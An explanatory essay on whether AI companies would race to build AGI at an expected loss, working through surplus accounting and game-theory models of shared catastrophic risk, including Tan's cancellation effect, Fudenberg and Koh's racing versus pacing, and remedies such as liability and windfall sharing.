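# Would companies accept expected losses to win the race to AGI?

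## What the question means: surplus, expected value and races

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a few other companies are trying to build it, and they expect large profits if they get there first. Several of their leaders also think it could lead to catastrophe. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors in its filing to sell shares to the public that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slowing the development of AI's capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced their support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against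 Catastrophe*), but the companies have kept trying to build AGI.

Would a profit-seeking company run such a risk even if it expected a loss? Or does the bet look like a losing one only to outsiders, because the company would not pay for most of the damage if things went wrong? People who argue about this often use the same words for different calculations, so the terms need to be clear.

Definitions of AGI vary. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, uses the term for systems that could match or outdo people at many kinds of mental work, which is close to the meaning above. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses it for systems that can do every human cognitive task at superhuman speed. Tan uses this stronger definition to justify assuming that whoever reaches AGI second gets almost nothing.

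### Revenue, surplus and profit

Macmillan's *Producer Surplus and the Supply Curve*, a page from an economics textbook, uses the example of five students who each own a used book. The lowest prices they would accept are $5 for Andrew, $15 for Betty, $25 for Carlos, $35 for Donna and $45 for Engelbert. At a price of $30, the first three sell and gain $25, $15 and $5. The total of $45 is their producer surplus, the amount sellers receive above the variable cost of supplying a good, meaning the cost they would avoid by not supplying it. If the three buyers would have paid up to $50, $40 and $35, they gain $20, $10 and $5. Their total gain of $35 is consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have paid above what they do pay.

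Unlike a student with an old book, who has no fixed costs, an AI company has enormous ones because it must train a model before it can sell anything. *Producer Surplus* (2025), a University of Virginia teaching note, states that a firm's profit equals its producer surplus "minus sunk (unavoidable) costs". Suppose a company spends $1,000 on training, charges each customer $20 a year, and spends $5 a year serving each one. With 100 customers, its revenue is $2,000, its producer surplus is $1,500 and its profit is $500. With only 60 customers, revenue falls to $1,200 and surplus to $900, so the company loses $100.

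The company with 60 customers should still keep selling, because it would lose the whole $1,000 if it switched the model off. According to 1Cademy, a collection of study notes, producer surplus compares selling with producing nothing while still owing the fixed costs, whereas profit compares selling with leaving the market and owing nothing. The same accounts can therefore show a gain on one comparison and a loss on the other, and the same is true of the bet on AGI.

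A company can have large sales and still lose money, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. It made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes that had risen in value (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Producer surplus is harder to determine. The company's bill for compute and infrastructure does not establish it, because the bill covers more than serving customers. For the same reason, Sacra, an investor research firm, cautions that the bill does not establish a gross margin.

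Some of the surplus may also end up with suppliers. According to the Virginia note, when a growing industry bids up the price of an input, part of the gain goes to the input's owners. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that premium is extra profit for the owners of the chips and data centers, but a company can sell a lot of AI and still keep little of what its customers pay.

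### The prize, and the danger to others

A company's incentive to race depends on the prize, which is the extra profit it expects from being first instead of second. In Tan's model, AGI has a commercial value V, and the follower's share of it is S. The leader, meaning the firm that deploys first, collects (1 − S)V and the follower collects SV, so the prize before the cost of deployment is (1 − 2S)V. If V is 100 and the follower keeps a fifth, the leader gets 80, the follower gets 20 and the prize is 60. If the follower gets nothing, the prize is the full 100. If they split the market evenly, there is no prize, however valuable AGI may be. The prize doesn't include consumer surplus, so a technology could be very valuable to its users and still give firms little reason to race.

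Economists have modelled races for a prize since the patent-race papers of Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in which firms compete to develop an invention. In those models, research creates no shared danger. Armstrong and colleagues (2016) showed how wanting to finish first could lead AI developers to sacrifice safety, and several papers from 2026 study races in which one catastrophe hits every competitor.

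Such a catastrophe involves an externality, which is a cost or benefit that someone's action imposes on others and that the person acting does not count, such as a factory's smoke. The safety externality is the part of the danger a firm creates that falls on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) defines it precisely using the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year amounts to a probability of about 11 percent. In a race of three equal labs, a lab that speeds up adds to the hazard for all three but counts only a third of what it adds, while it keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner and improves its odds of winning the prize.

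If a common rule made the labs act as a single company, that distortion would disappear. Gan uses such a rule as the benchmark for judging the race. The benchmark covers only the labs, and Gan says explicitly that it leaves out consumer surplus and the losses of people who own no stake in a lab.

### One bet, several expected values

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This definition does not specify whose outcomes to count or what to compare them with.

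Take two firms. The first to deploy AGI wins a prize of 100 and pays 5 to deploy, and the other firm gets nothing. There is a 30 percent chance that the deployment ends in a catastrophe. In that case the prize never arrives and each firm loses 300. (The units are arbitrary.)

If the winner ignores the damage a catastrophe would do to it and counts only the 30% chance that the prize fails to arrive, it expects 0.7 × 100 − 5 = +65. Including its own share of the damage subtracts another 0.3 × 300 = 90, leaving −25. The follower spends nothing and wins nothing but suffers the same damage, so it expects −90. Tan's formulas for a leader, a follower and the two together give the same results. Tan models sovereign states, but the arithmetic also applies to any two rivals that would suffer the same loss.

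| Whose outcomes | Compared with | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner, ignoring its loss in a catastrophe | Nobody builds | 0.7 × 100 − 5 | +65 |
| The winner, counting its own loss | Nobody builds | 70 − 5 − 90 | −25 |
| The follower | Nobody builds | −0.3 × 300 | −90 |
| The winner, counting its own loss | The rival builds instead | −25 − (−90) | +65 |
| Both firms together | Nobody builds | −25 − 90 | −115 |

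The figure of +65 appears twice, for different reasons. In the top row, the firm ignores the damage. In the fourth, it counts the damage in full, but the 90 cancels out because the firm would suffer it either way. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, with a loss of 3,000 to each firm, the winner would expect −835 and the follower −900 relative to a world without AGI, so being first would still be worth 65 more than being second.

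This is the arithmetic behind a familiar argument, which the LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up as "if we don't build it, then they will". The argument depends on how likely the rival is to build. A firm that holds back expects −90 only if its rival is certain to go ahead, and zero if the rival would hold back too. If the firm is sure to be first when it moves, it expects to lose 25 by moving. By waiting, it expects to lose 90 times the probability that the rival builds instead, so moving is better once that probability passes 25/90, or about 28 percent. A company that believes its rivals are nearly sure to build will act on the fourth row of the table, while one that thinks they could be persuaded to stop has reason to consider the second.

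A firm also doesn't know in advance that it will win. With even odds, each firm in the race expects −57.5, half of the joint −115. That is much worse than if neither built, so neither firm would want the race to begin. But it is 32.5 better than standing aside while the other builds, so either might still join.

The loss of 300 can represent different things. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster harms the two firms only by ending their future profits. Tan's figure is the money value of a general ruin that the players would suffer along with everyone else. A company that could lose only its business faces a smaller loss than a founder who is thinking about his family, so the sign of the second row can depend on which of them is deciding. If the loss were 200 instead of 300, the winner would expect +5.

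The last row shows only that the two firms, taken together, lose by the bet. It leaves out the effects on everyone else. Consumer surplus could raise the total for society, perhaps by a lot, if AGI went well and its users got most of the benefit. Losses to people outside the firms would reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives a sense of the size of those losses. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of average GDP per head. In earlier work, however, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

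Much of the dispute about racing to AGI is over which row of the table governs a company's choice. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) concludes that when the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe would reach them whether they took part or not. Fudenberg and Koh find that shared danger can also restrain rivals: when the hazard is high enough, one firm racing at full speed no longer gives the other enough reason to do the same. Another view is that racing has a positive expected value for the firm itself, because other people bear most of the loss and limited liability caps what shareholders can lose. The companies themselves argue that the world is safer with them in the lead than with a less careful rival there. If the rival's system carried a 40 percent chance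 of catastrophe instead of 30, a company that followed would have an expected value of −120, and by its own reckoning staying ahead would be worth 95 instead of 65.

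## The view that firms will race at an expected loss

A firm might pursue AGI at an expected loss because staying out would not protect it. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, told UChicago Harris that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In the two-firm example, entering at even odds (−57.5) is better than standing aside while the rival builds AGI (−90).

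The example leaves out development costs, which real firms must pay before they know who has won. A firm would spend at most the difference of 32.5 on development for an even chance of winning, and at most 6.5 in a race of ten equal firms. High costs could therefore keep a firm out of the race, but fear of the catastrophe couldn't, as long as the others were going to run the same risk anyway.

### Speed, safety and the number of firms

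In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI, which reduces the firm's chance of reaching it first. Firms therefore choose how much risk to create, whereas the two-firm example fixes the risk at 30 percent.

If the industry's total resources are held fixed, the race becomes more dangerous as the number of firms grows, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. A simple example helps show why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. If one of two equal firms speeds up by 10 percent, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, a relative increase of about 5 percent. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10 to 10.9 percent, a relative increase of about 9 percent. A lone developer can't improve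 its chance of winning, so its only reason to hurry is to get the profits sooner.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a market size above which firms race at an expected loss. They seem to measure size by the number of firms, because the Harris account links one side of the cutoff to markets with fewer players.

The same cutoff determines what happens when every firm gets more resources. AGI always arrives sooner. With few firms, the extra resources may also make it safer, since developers can do more safety work alongside their work on capabilities. With many firms, the effect on risk reverses. Two motives may explain this. A firm wants to beat its rivals, and it also cares how soon AGI arrives, whoever builds it. If it expects AGI to be good for it on average, both motives favor speed. The second weakens when resources are plentiful, because AGI is coming soon anyway, and the firm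 can shift effort to safety. If it expects AGI to be bad for it, its wish to delay AGI slows it down, but less so when resources are plentiful.

A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few developers. Dziuda prefers policies that would first limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The model also implies that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies investing billions in AI may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds everyone relieves each of them of the pressure to cut safety.

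A year earlier, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors and a more pessimistic one about two-firm races. Each developer in this model decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions give it a stronger product and a better chance of winning, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everybody. The least careful developer alone determines the risk. If one firm has dropped all its restrictions, the other can't make the world safer by keeping its own, and keeping them lowers its chance of winning. It is therefore always an equilibrium for every firm to drop all its restrictions, meaning that no firm gains by changing its choice alone.

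With the prize of 100, the loss of 300 and no deployment cost, two firms that both stay at a perfectly safe level have even chances of winning and expect 50 each. If both drop all restrictions and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, each expects −55. Whether they can stay at the safe level depends on how decisive a small advantage is. When a slightly stronger product is almost certain to win, a firm can raise its expected prize from 50 to nearly 100 by loosening its restrictions a little, with hardly any extra risk. Its rival then has the same reason to go a little further. Polborn shows that, however small the prize is relative to the catastrophe, there is some degree of decisiveness at which the only equilibrium is for everyone to drop all restrictions. If the firms value winning differently, the one that values it most determines how much restraint the group can maintain.

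Extra competitors help in Polborn's model because each firm has less to gain from a small advantage. The same is true in the lottery, where the firm in the race of ten gained only 0.9 percentage points by speeding up, against 2.4 for the firm in the race of two, but would lose just as much in a catastrophe. However, under Polborn's condition for restraint to last, a third competitor makes restraint harder once the prize is larger than the loss from a catastrophe. Firms also face different choices in the two papers, so the papers' disagreement doesn't establish whether a market of two AI companies would be safer than a market of five.

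Polborn's historical example is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking at first that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind. He later decided to go ahead if the odds of disaster were below about three in a million, and the calculated odds were slightly lower. Polborn dismisses that precision as fantasy and suggests that 1 percent might have been more realistic. Still, the risk Compton believed he was accepting was about 100,000 times smaller than the 30 percent in the example. He accepted a shared danger because he feared a rival, but there is no sign that he thought the project carried an expected loss.

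### Why the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan looks at the end of the race, when two players are able to deploy AGI and have only to decide whether to do it. V and S are the value of AGI and the follower's share of it, as before. AGI turns out to be safe with probability π, deployment costs the leader I, and a catastrophe costs each player D. The leader's expected value L and the follower's expected value F are:

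L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

In the example, π is 0.7 and S is zero, which gives the −25 and −90 found earlier. A player who expects its rival to deploy will want to go first if L is larger than F. Subtracting one from the other gives:

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, cancels out because it is the same in both lines. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Because of it, the leader's advantage in the example is 65 whether the loss is 300 or 600.

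The preemption threshold is the value of AGI at which leading and following are equally good. Above it, each player wants to deploy before the other can. Setting L equal to F gives V = I / [(1 − 2S)π], which is 5/0.7, or 7.1. The survival threshold is the value at which the leader breaks even compared with a world where nobody builds. Setting L equal to zero gives V = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π], which is 95/0.7, or 135.7. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A prize of 100 falls in this region, so both players will race even though the winner expects to lose 25.

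When the loss doubles, the survival threshold rises from 135.7 to 264.3 and the preemption threshold stays at 7.1. This is what Tan means by saying the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. The players race for the same prizes as before, but races for prizes between 135.7 and 264.3, which used to be profitable for the winner, are now losing ones.

Tan's paper contains two slips here, neither of which affects the main result. It writes the width of the region as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold, which is negative and falls as D rises. The subtraction has to be reversed to show that the region widens. The paper also gives the wrong condition for the region to exist. The region exists when the preemption threshold is below the survival threshold, which requires D > SI / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)]. If the follower gets nothing, any loss above zero is enough, and if it keeps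 a fifth of the value, D has to exceed only 5.6. Tan instead prints D > [πV(1 − 2S) − I] / (1 − π), which comes to 216.7 in the example. When S is zero, that is the loss at which a prize of 100 stops being worth winning. Tan's condition tests whether one particular prize lies below the survival threshold, which isn't necessary for the region to exist.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds back from a first strike survives if its enemy holds back too, so the value of waiting is about zero instead of −90. With the example's numbers, a first strike would make sense only for a prize above 135.7. Doubling the destruction would raise that threshold to 264.3, so a more destructive war is a better deterrent. In the AGI race as Tan describes it, a player who waits is still exposed to the rival's catastrophe, so the prospect of catastrophe does not deter players from racing.

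The probability of catastrophe doesn't cancel completely, because a catastrophe also destroys the prize, but it has to be extremely high to change a firm's choice. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 5, leading is better than following as long as AGI has more than a 5 percent chance of being safe. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens everyone, wouldn't slow the race much by itself. If such a disaster raised both firms' estimate of the risk from 30 to 50 percent, the advantage of leading would fall from 65 to 45, and leading would still be better. Tan accepts that the disaster could help if it led governments to change what the players stand to win or lose.

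Waiting until AGI is safer could leave both firms better off. In Tan's model, the chance that AGI is safe is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed of learning. Doubling that time squares the remaining risk, so a 30 percent chance of catastrophe becomes 9 percent. If both firms waited that long and the prize stayed at 100, each would expect +16 with even odds of winning, instead of −57.5.

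But neither firm can count on reaching that date. If a firm knows that its rival will deploy on a certain day, it would rather deploy the day before, when the danger is almost the same and the prize is still available. The rival can work this out and plan to deploy a day earlier still. Economists have studied this unravelling since the 1980s, and Tan builds on their work, although his thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment. The unravelling requires some future day on which a firm would certainly deploy. In the example, that day comes once the chance of safety passes about 76 percent, because the winner then expects a gain even compared with a world without AGI. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to when the chance of safety is 5 percent or to the date when AGI first becomes technically possible.

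### Making the leader pay, or share

Tan's remedies aim at the value of AGI above which deployment benefits the two players taken together. Their combined expected value is πV − 2(1 − π)D − I, which turns positive at 264.3 in the example. That is far above 135.7, because a leader thinking only of itself leaves out its rival's loss. (Tan calls this the social planner's threshold, but the planner counts nobody outside the race.)

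One remedy is a liability that only the leader faces. Before deploying, it would have to put money in escrow or back a catastrophe bond, and it would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Because the follower doesn't face this cost, the cost doesn't cancel out when a firm compares leading with following. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D, twice the cost of the catastrophe, would raise the preemption threshold to 264.3, the same as the planner's. In the example, that liability is 600, six times the prize. Tan admits that no company or state could post that much for a global catastrophe, and recommends the idea mainly for disasters that people would survive. A smaller liability would still help, since anything above 217 would stop a prize of 100 from starting a race.

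However, firms would still race at a loss to themselves under the liability, because it raises the survival threshold by exactly as much as the preemption threshold. With a liability of 600, the players race at a loss for any prize between 264.3 and 392.9. For a prize of 300, the leader would expect −65 and the follower −90, but together they would now gain 25 if we exclude the lost deposit, which somebody else would receive. Tan's claim that the liability closes the suicide region is true only if the planner's threshold is the top of the region.

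Tan also says the leader would forfeit the deposit for any uncertified deployment, whether or not a catastrophe followed, but the formula counts that loss only when one does. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 180 would have the same effect as one of 600 in the formula, and when the prize is 100, a deposit of 65 would remove the advantage of going first without a certificate. That is much closer to what a company could pay, though the scheme would depend on a certificate that reliably distinguished safe systems from unsafe ones.

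The other remedy is to guarantee the follower a share of the value. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, under which AI developers would give away part of any enormous profits. Each dollar the leader gives the follower narrows the gap between them by two dollars, because the leader loses a dollar and the follower gains one. If the clause sent the money to the public instead, each dollar would narrow the gap by only one.

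| Follower's share | Liability on the leader | Players race above | Leader expects a gain above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.1 | 135.7 |
| 0% | 300 | 135.7 | 264.3 |
| 0% | 600 | 264.3 | 392.9 |
| 20% | 0 | 11.9 | 169.6 |
| 40% | 0 | 35.7 | 226.2 |
| 48.6% | 0 | 264.3 | 264.3 |

Tan's formula for the share that closes the region is S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]. If k is the expected loss divided by the cost of deployment, (1 − π)D/I, then S* = k/(1 + 2k). In the example, k is 18, so S* is 18/37, or about 0.49. Tan derives the formula by setting the preemption threshold equal to the planner's, but setting it equal to the survival threshold gives the same answer, because if leading and following are equally good and together break even, each must break even alone. Unlike liability, sharing therefore ends both racing at a private loss and racing at a joint loss.

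However, stopping a race for AGI worth 100 would require giving the follower more than 46 percent. Giving 20 percent barely changes anything, and even at 40 percent the players would race for anything worth more than 35.7. The share must be this large because deployment costs so little compared with the value of AGI that even a small advantage to the leader is worth racing for.

Tan sees monitoring as a partial solution. If inspectors could show that a rival was years away from AGI, the leader could wait for better safety research. But near the end of the race, a firm that learned from inspections that it was about to lose might panic and rush out an unfinished system. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

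*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that would arrange for labs to share computing power, data and intellectual property. These deals would speed up progress, so the broker would charge a fee to cover the added risk of catastrophe. (Economists call a charge for harm to others Pigouvian.) Labs that tried to get around the broker would lose access to future deals. In this model the suicide region eventually closes, but the labs might sprint before it does, so the broker must start before capabilities advance too quickly. The scheme also assumes that sharing is worth much more to the labs than the fee, and that they would find it expensive to arrange and check such deals themselves.

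### What has to be true for the argument to work

The follower's −90 depends on the rival deploying anyway. Tan assumes a race already under way, in which each player expects the other to accelerate. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for RAND, an American research organization, in which the players choose whether to accelerate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the risk outweighs the advantage of moving first, although the RAND researchers expect incentives to keep favoring acceleration. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, when the risk is high, racing is the best response only if the rival races too.

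Statements by the companies' leaders are partly consistent with this assumption. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both men were describing a race that they would rather not be in but did not expect their rivals to leave. Their remarks don't show whether either company expected to lose by racing, or only to gain less than it would from a slower race.

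The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whoever wins. If the rival's system carried a 20 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 30, the follower would expect −60, and leading would be better by 35 instead of 65. Below about 8 percent, the firm should let its rival win. (A firm that thinks its rival is less careful has an extra reason to race, which Tan calls the "saviour premium".)

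A firm's decision to join could also raise the risk of catastrophe, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that additional firms make the race more dangerous. Suppose a second firm is deciding whether to join, and the risk is 30 percent if it stays out. At even odds, joining is better only if it raises the risk to no more than about 39 percent. If the loss from a catastrophe is 600 instead of 300, the limit falls to 35 percent. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again once a firm's own choice affects the odds. This is probably the weakest point in the argument that a firm "may as well participate", at least for a company large enough to change how fast its rivals move. The argument is much stronger for a small company whose entry would hardly affect the odds.

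Tan lists equal losses for the two players as another simplification, but the result doesn't depend on it. Each player compares its own position as leader with its own position as follower, so if one lost 300 and the other 3,000, each loss would still cancel out of that player's comparison. The result does require each player to lose the same amount in either role. That is plausible if everyone dies. After a disaster that people survive, the company whose system caused it would probably face lawsuits, angry regulators and departing customers, while its rival might gain business. Those extra losses work like Tan's liability, and in the example they would have to reach 217 to stop the race.

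Finally, Tan's argument is about states, chiefly the United States and China. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the same argument about those two countries without the mathematics. It says that coming second means guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty, and that the rational move is to ignore the risk of extinction. That last claim is less precise than Tan's result, in which the players do count the risk and would gladly accept a world where neither of them deployed.

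Some of the numbers would probably be different for two companies. A company that comes second to AGI could still have customers, or sell itself to the winner, while a state that loses its independence may have nothing left. Two companies in the same country also have a government that can order both to stop, but the United States and China have no government above them.

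## The view that shared danger can hold rivals back

The racing models treat the rival's plans as fixed, but a firm that slows down may change them. A company that already earns large profits and its rival both have a lot to lose in a catastrophe, so both might gain by slowing down together. If each can see what the other is doing and respond at once by speeding up again, neither gains much by speeding up first, and they might restrain each other without any law or treaty.

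In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when shared danger would hold rivals back. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Progress in safety research and institutions raises a safety threshold at a fixed speed g, slower than full-speed development. Below the threshold, AI is harmless. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms face a risk of catastrophe that either stays constant or grows as that firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Development costs nothing, and a catastrophe simply ends both firms' profits.

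### Racing and pacing

The racing strategy is to develop at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on the firms' positions. Two tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up and the leader chooses its best response, which can mean waiting and losing its lead.

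To compare the two, let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows from its own development at full speed, and β the rate at which a rival's full-speed development shrinks it. When both race, profits grow at α − β until a catastrophe ends them. When both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), but the firms face no hazard. A growing stream of profit is worth its current annual amount divided by the discount rate, plus the hazard, minus the growth rate. With a discount rate of r and a constant hazard of λ, each unit of current annual profit is therefore worth:

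Joint pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

Joint racing: 1 / [r + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), that is, when the hazard the firms avoid is at least as large as the growth they give up. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give joint racing the same value.

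Suppose safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race (α − β = 0.10). Pacing gives up 5 percentage points of growth, so both firms prefer it once the effective hazard reaches 5 percent a year. With a discount rate of 15 percent, a firm is worth 10 times its current annual profit if both pace. If both race, it is worth 12.5 times that profit at a hazard of 3 percent and 7.7 times at a hazard of 8 percent.

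Pacing becomes possible at 5 percent, but firms that are racing don't switch to it at that point. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)α, because it gives up its own growth and gets no relief from its rival's. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, the loss is 15 percent a year, and racing remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds that rate.

If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, firms can't keep pacing. A firm that breaks away and races forever becomes the leader, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much, whatever its rival does. Even at 4 percent a year, which means about a one-in-three chance of a catastrophe within ten years, both firms would rather race than pace. They would not be accepting an expected loss, because the race is worth more to them than restraint.

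Between 5 and 15 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. If both firms race, they are worse off than if both had paced, but neither can fix that by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example, with different parameters, in which a firm has a small lead over a rival that never slows down. Racing is worth 0.3448 per unit of the leader's initial profit, and pacing until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396. The leader therefore keeps racing, even though the difference is only 1.5 percent.

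Above 15 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. A leader would rather slow down for a while even if it knew that its rival would keep racing. Only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, because the hazard depends on the more advanced firm. While the leader stays at the threshold, neither firm is at risk, and the leader values that safety more than the ground it loses to its rival.

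Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms give up less growth by keeping to its pace. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent. Restraint would also be easier if the firms cared about harm to others as well as their own profits.

However, a pacing equilibrium does not lead to restraint from every starting point. Models that are already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, and the firms give up growth while they wait. With the numbers above and a hazard of 8 percent, two tied firms would pause for up to about 2.3 years to let safety catch up. If safety needed longer, both would race. The case for self-restraint is therefore weaker if AI companies have already built systems far beyond what they know how to make safe.

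### What a firm can hide

In the analysis so far, each firm sees the other's capabilities immediately. Real companies have unreleased models, so Fudenberg and Koh also study a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. The rival can't see the model during the lag, and the model produces neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead before its rival notices. The rival may then race too, but it can't undo the lead.

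In the example, pacing lasts despite a lag of about 3.1 years when the hazard is 8 percent, one year when it is 6 percent, and six months when it is 5.5 percent. Below 5 percent pacing fails whatever the lag, and at 15 percent or more it can last despite any lag. Secrecy is therefore most damaging to pacing when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

A firm might even gain by giving up its secrecy, since a rival that can see the firm's unreleased models has less reason to fear that it is secretly racing ahead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, in the companies to track internal progress before deployment.

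### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A promise to cooperate is therefore unreliable unless someone enforces it. In a coordination game, each player prefers to cooperate if the other will, so the main problem is assuring each player that the other will cooperate.

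Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how the race could be either. They model two countries and assume that one of them will develop AGI. Each country chooses a baseline speed or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The winner receives A and the loser receives B. If both countries choose the same speed, each is equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

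A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger, and mutual restraint is stable if the loss is larger. The advantage of winning, A − B, matters only to the extent that accelerating improves a country's odds. If A − B is 100 and x is 0.2, a country gains 30 by accelerating alone. If each country would lose 300 in a catastrophe, restraint becomes stable once acceleration adds more than 10 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

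Mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is. One accelerating country exposes both to the full loss, so the other can't protect itself by holding back. The loss therefore cancels out of the other country's decision, and the same cancellation produces Tan's result. Abraham and colleagues want countries to be able to verify each other's restraint because, in all of their games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

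They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn ordinary returns on AI until it does. Suppose acceleration adds only 5 percentage points of risk. The expected loss from that risk is 15, which leaves a country that accelerates alone with a net gain of 15. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country will hold back if accelerating would reduce its ordinary returns by more than 1.7 a round. If the chance is 50 percent, the reduction has to exceed 15. A country tempted to accelerate is therefore harder to restrain when AGI seems close.

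RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is more pessimistic. In its simplest game, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the players sabotage each other. Repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment are added to the model.

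*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that the race is a stag hunt when the risk is high enough. A stag hunt is a coordination game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The running example shows how the game changes with the risk. Each entry is one firm's expected value, and if both firms build, each is equally likely to win.

| Risk of catastrophe | Both hold back | Build alone | Hold back while the rival builds | Both build |
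|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | +55 | −30 | +12.5 |
| 20% | 0 | +15 | −60 | −22.5 |
| 30% | 0 | −25 | −90 | −57.5 |

At a 10 percent risk, both firms would rather race than both hold back, so there is no dilemma. At 20 percent, they would both be better off holding back, but each gains by building whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 30 percent, it is a stag hunt, because a firm that expects its rival to hold back would do worse by building. The prisoner's dilemma begins at a risk of about 14 percent and becomes a stag hunt at about 24 percent.

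If we ignore the cost of deployment, the game becomes a stag hunt when the risk reaches the prize divided by the sum of the prize and the loss. If the loss is nine times the prize, that is 10 percent. The essay points out that Amodei and Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more, and concludes that, by the lab leaders' own estimates, an agreement is possible. But in the running example the loss is only three times the prize, so a firm that put the risk at 10 percent would prefer to race. Its loss would have to exceed 850 before building alone became a bad bet. Someone thinking about the death of everyone they know could easily set the loss that high, but a company that counts only its own profits might not.

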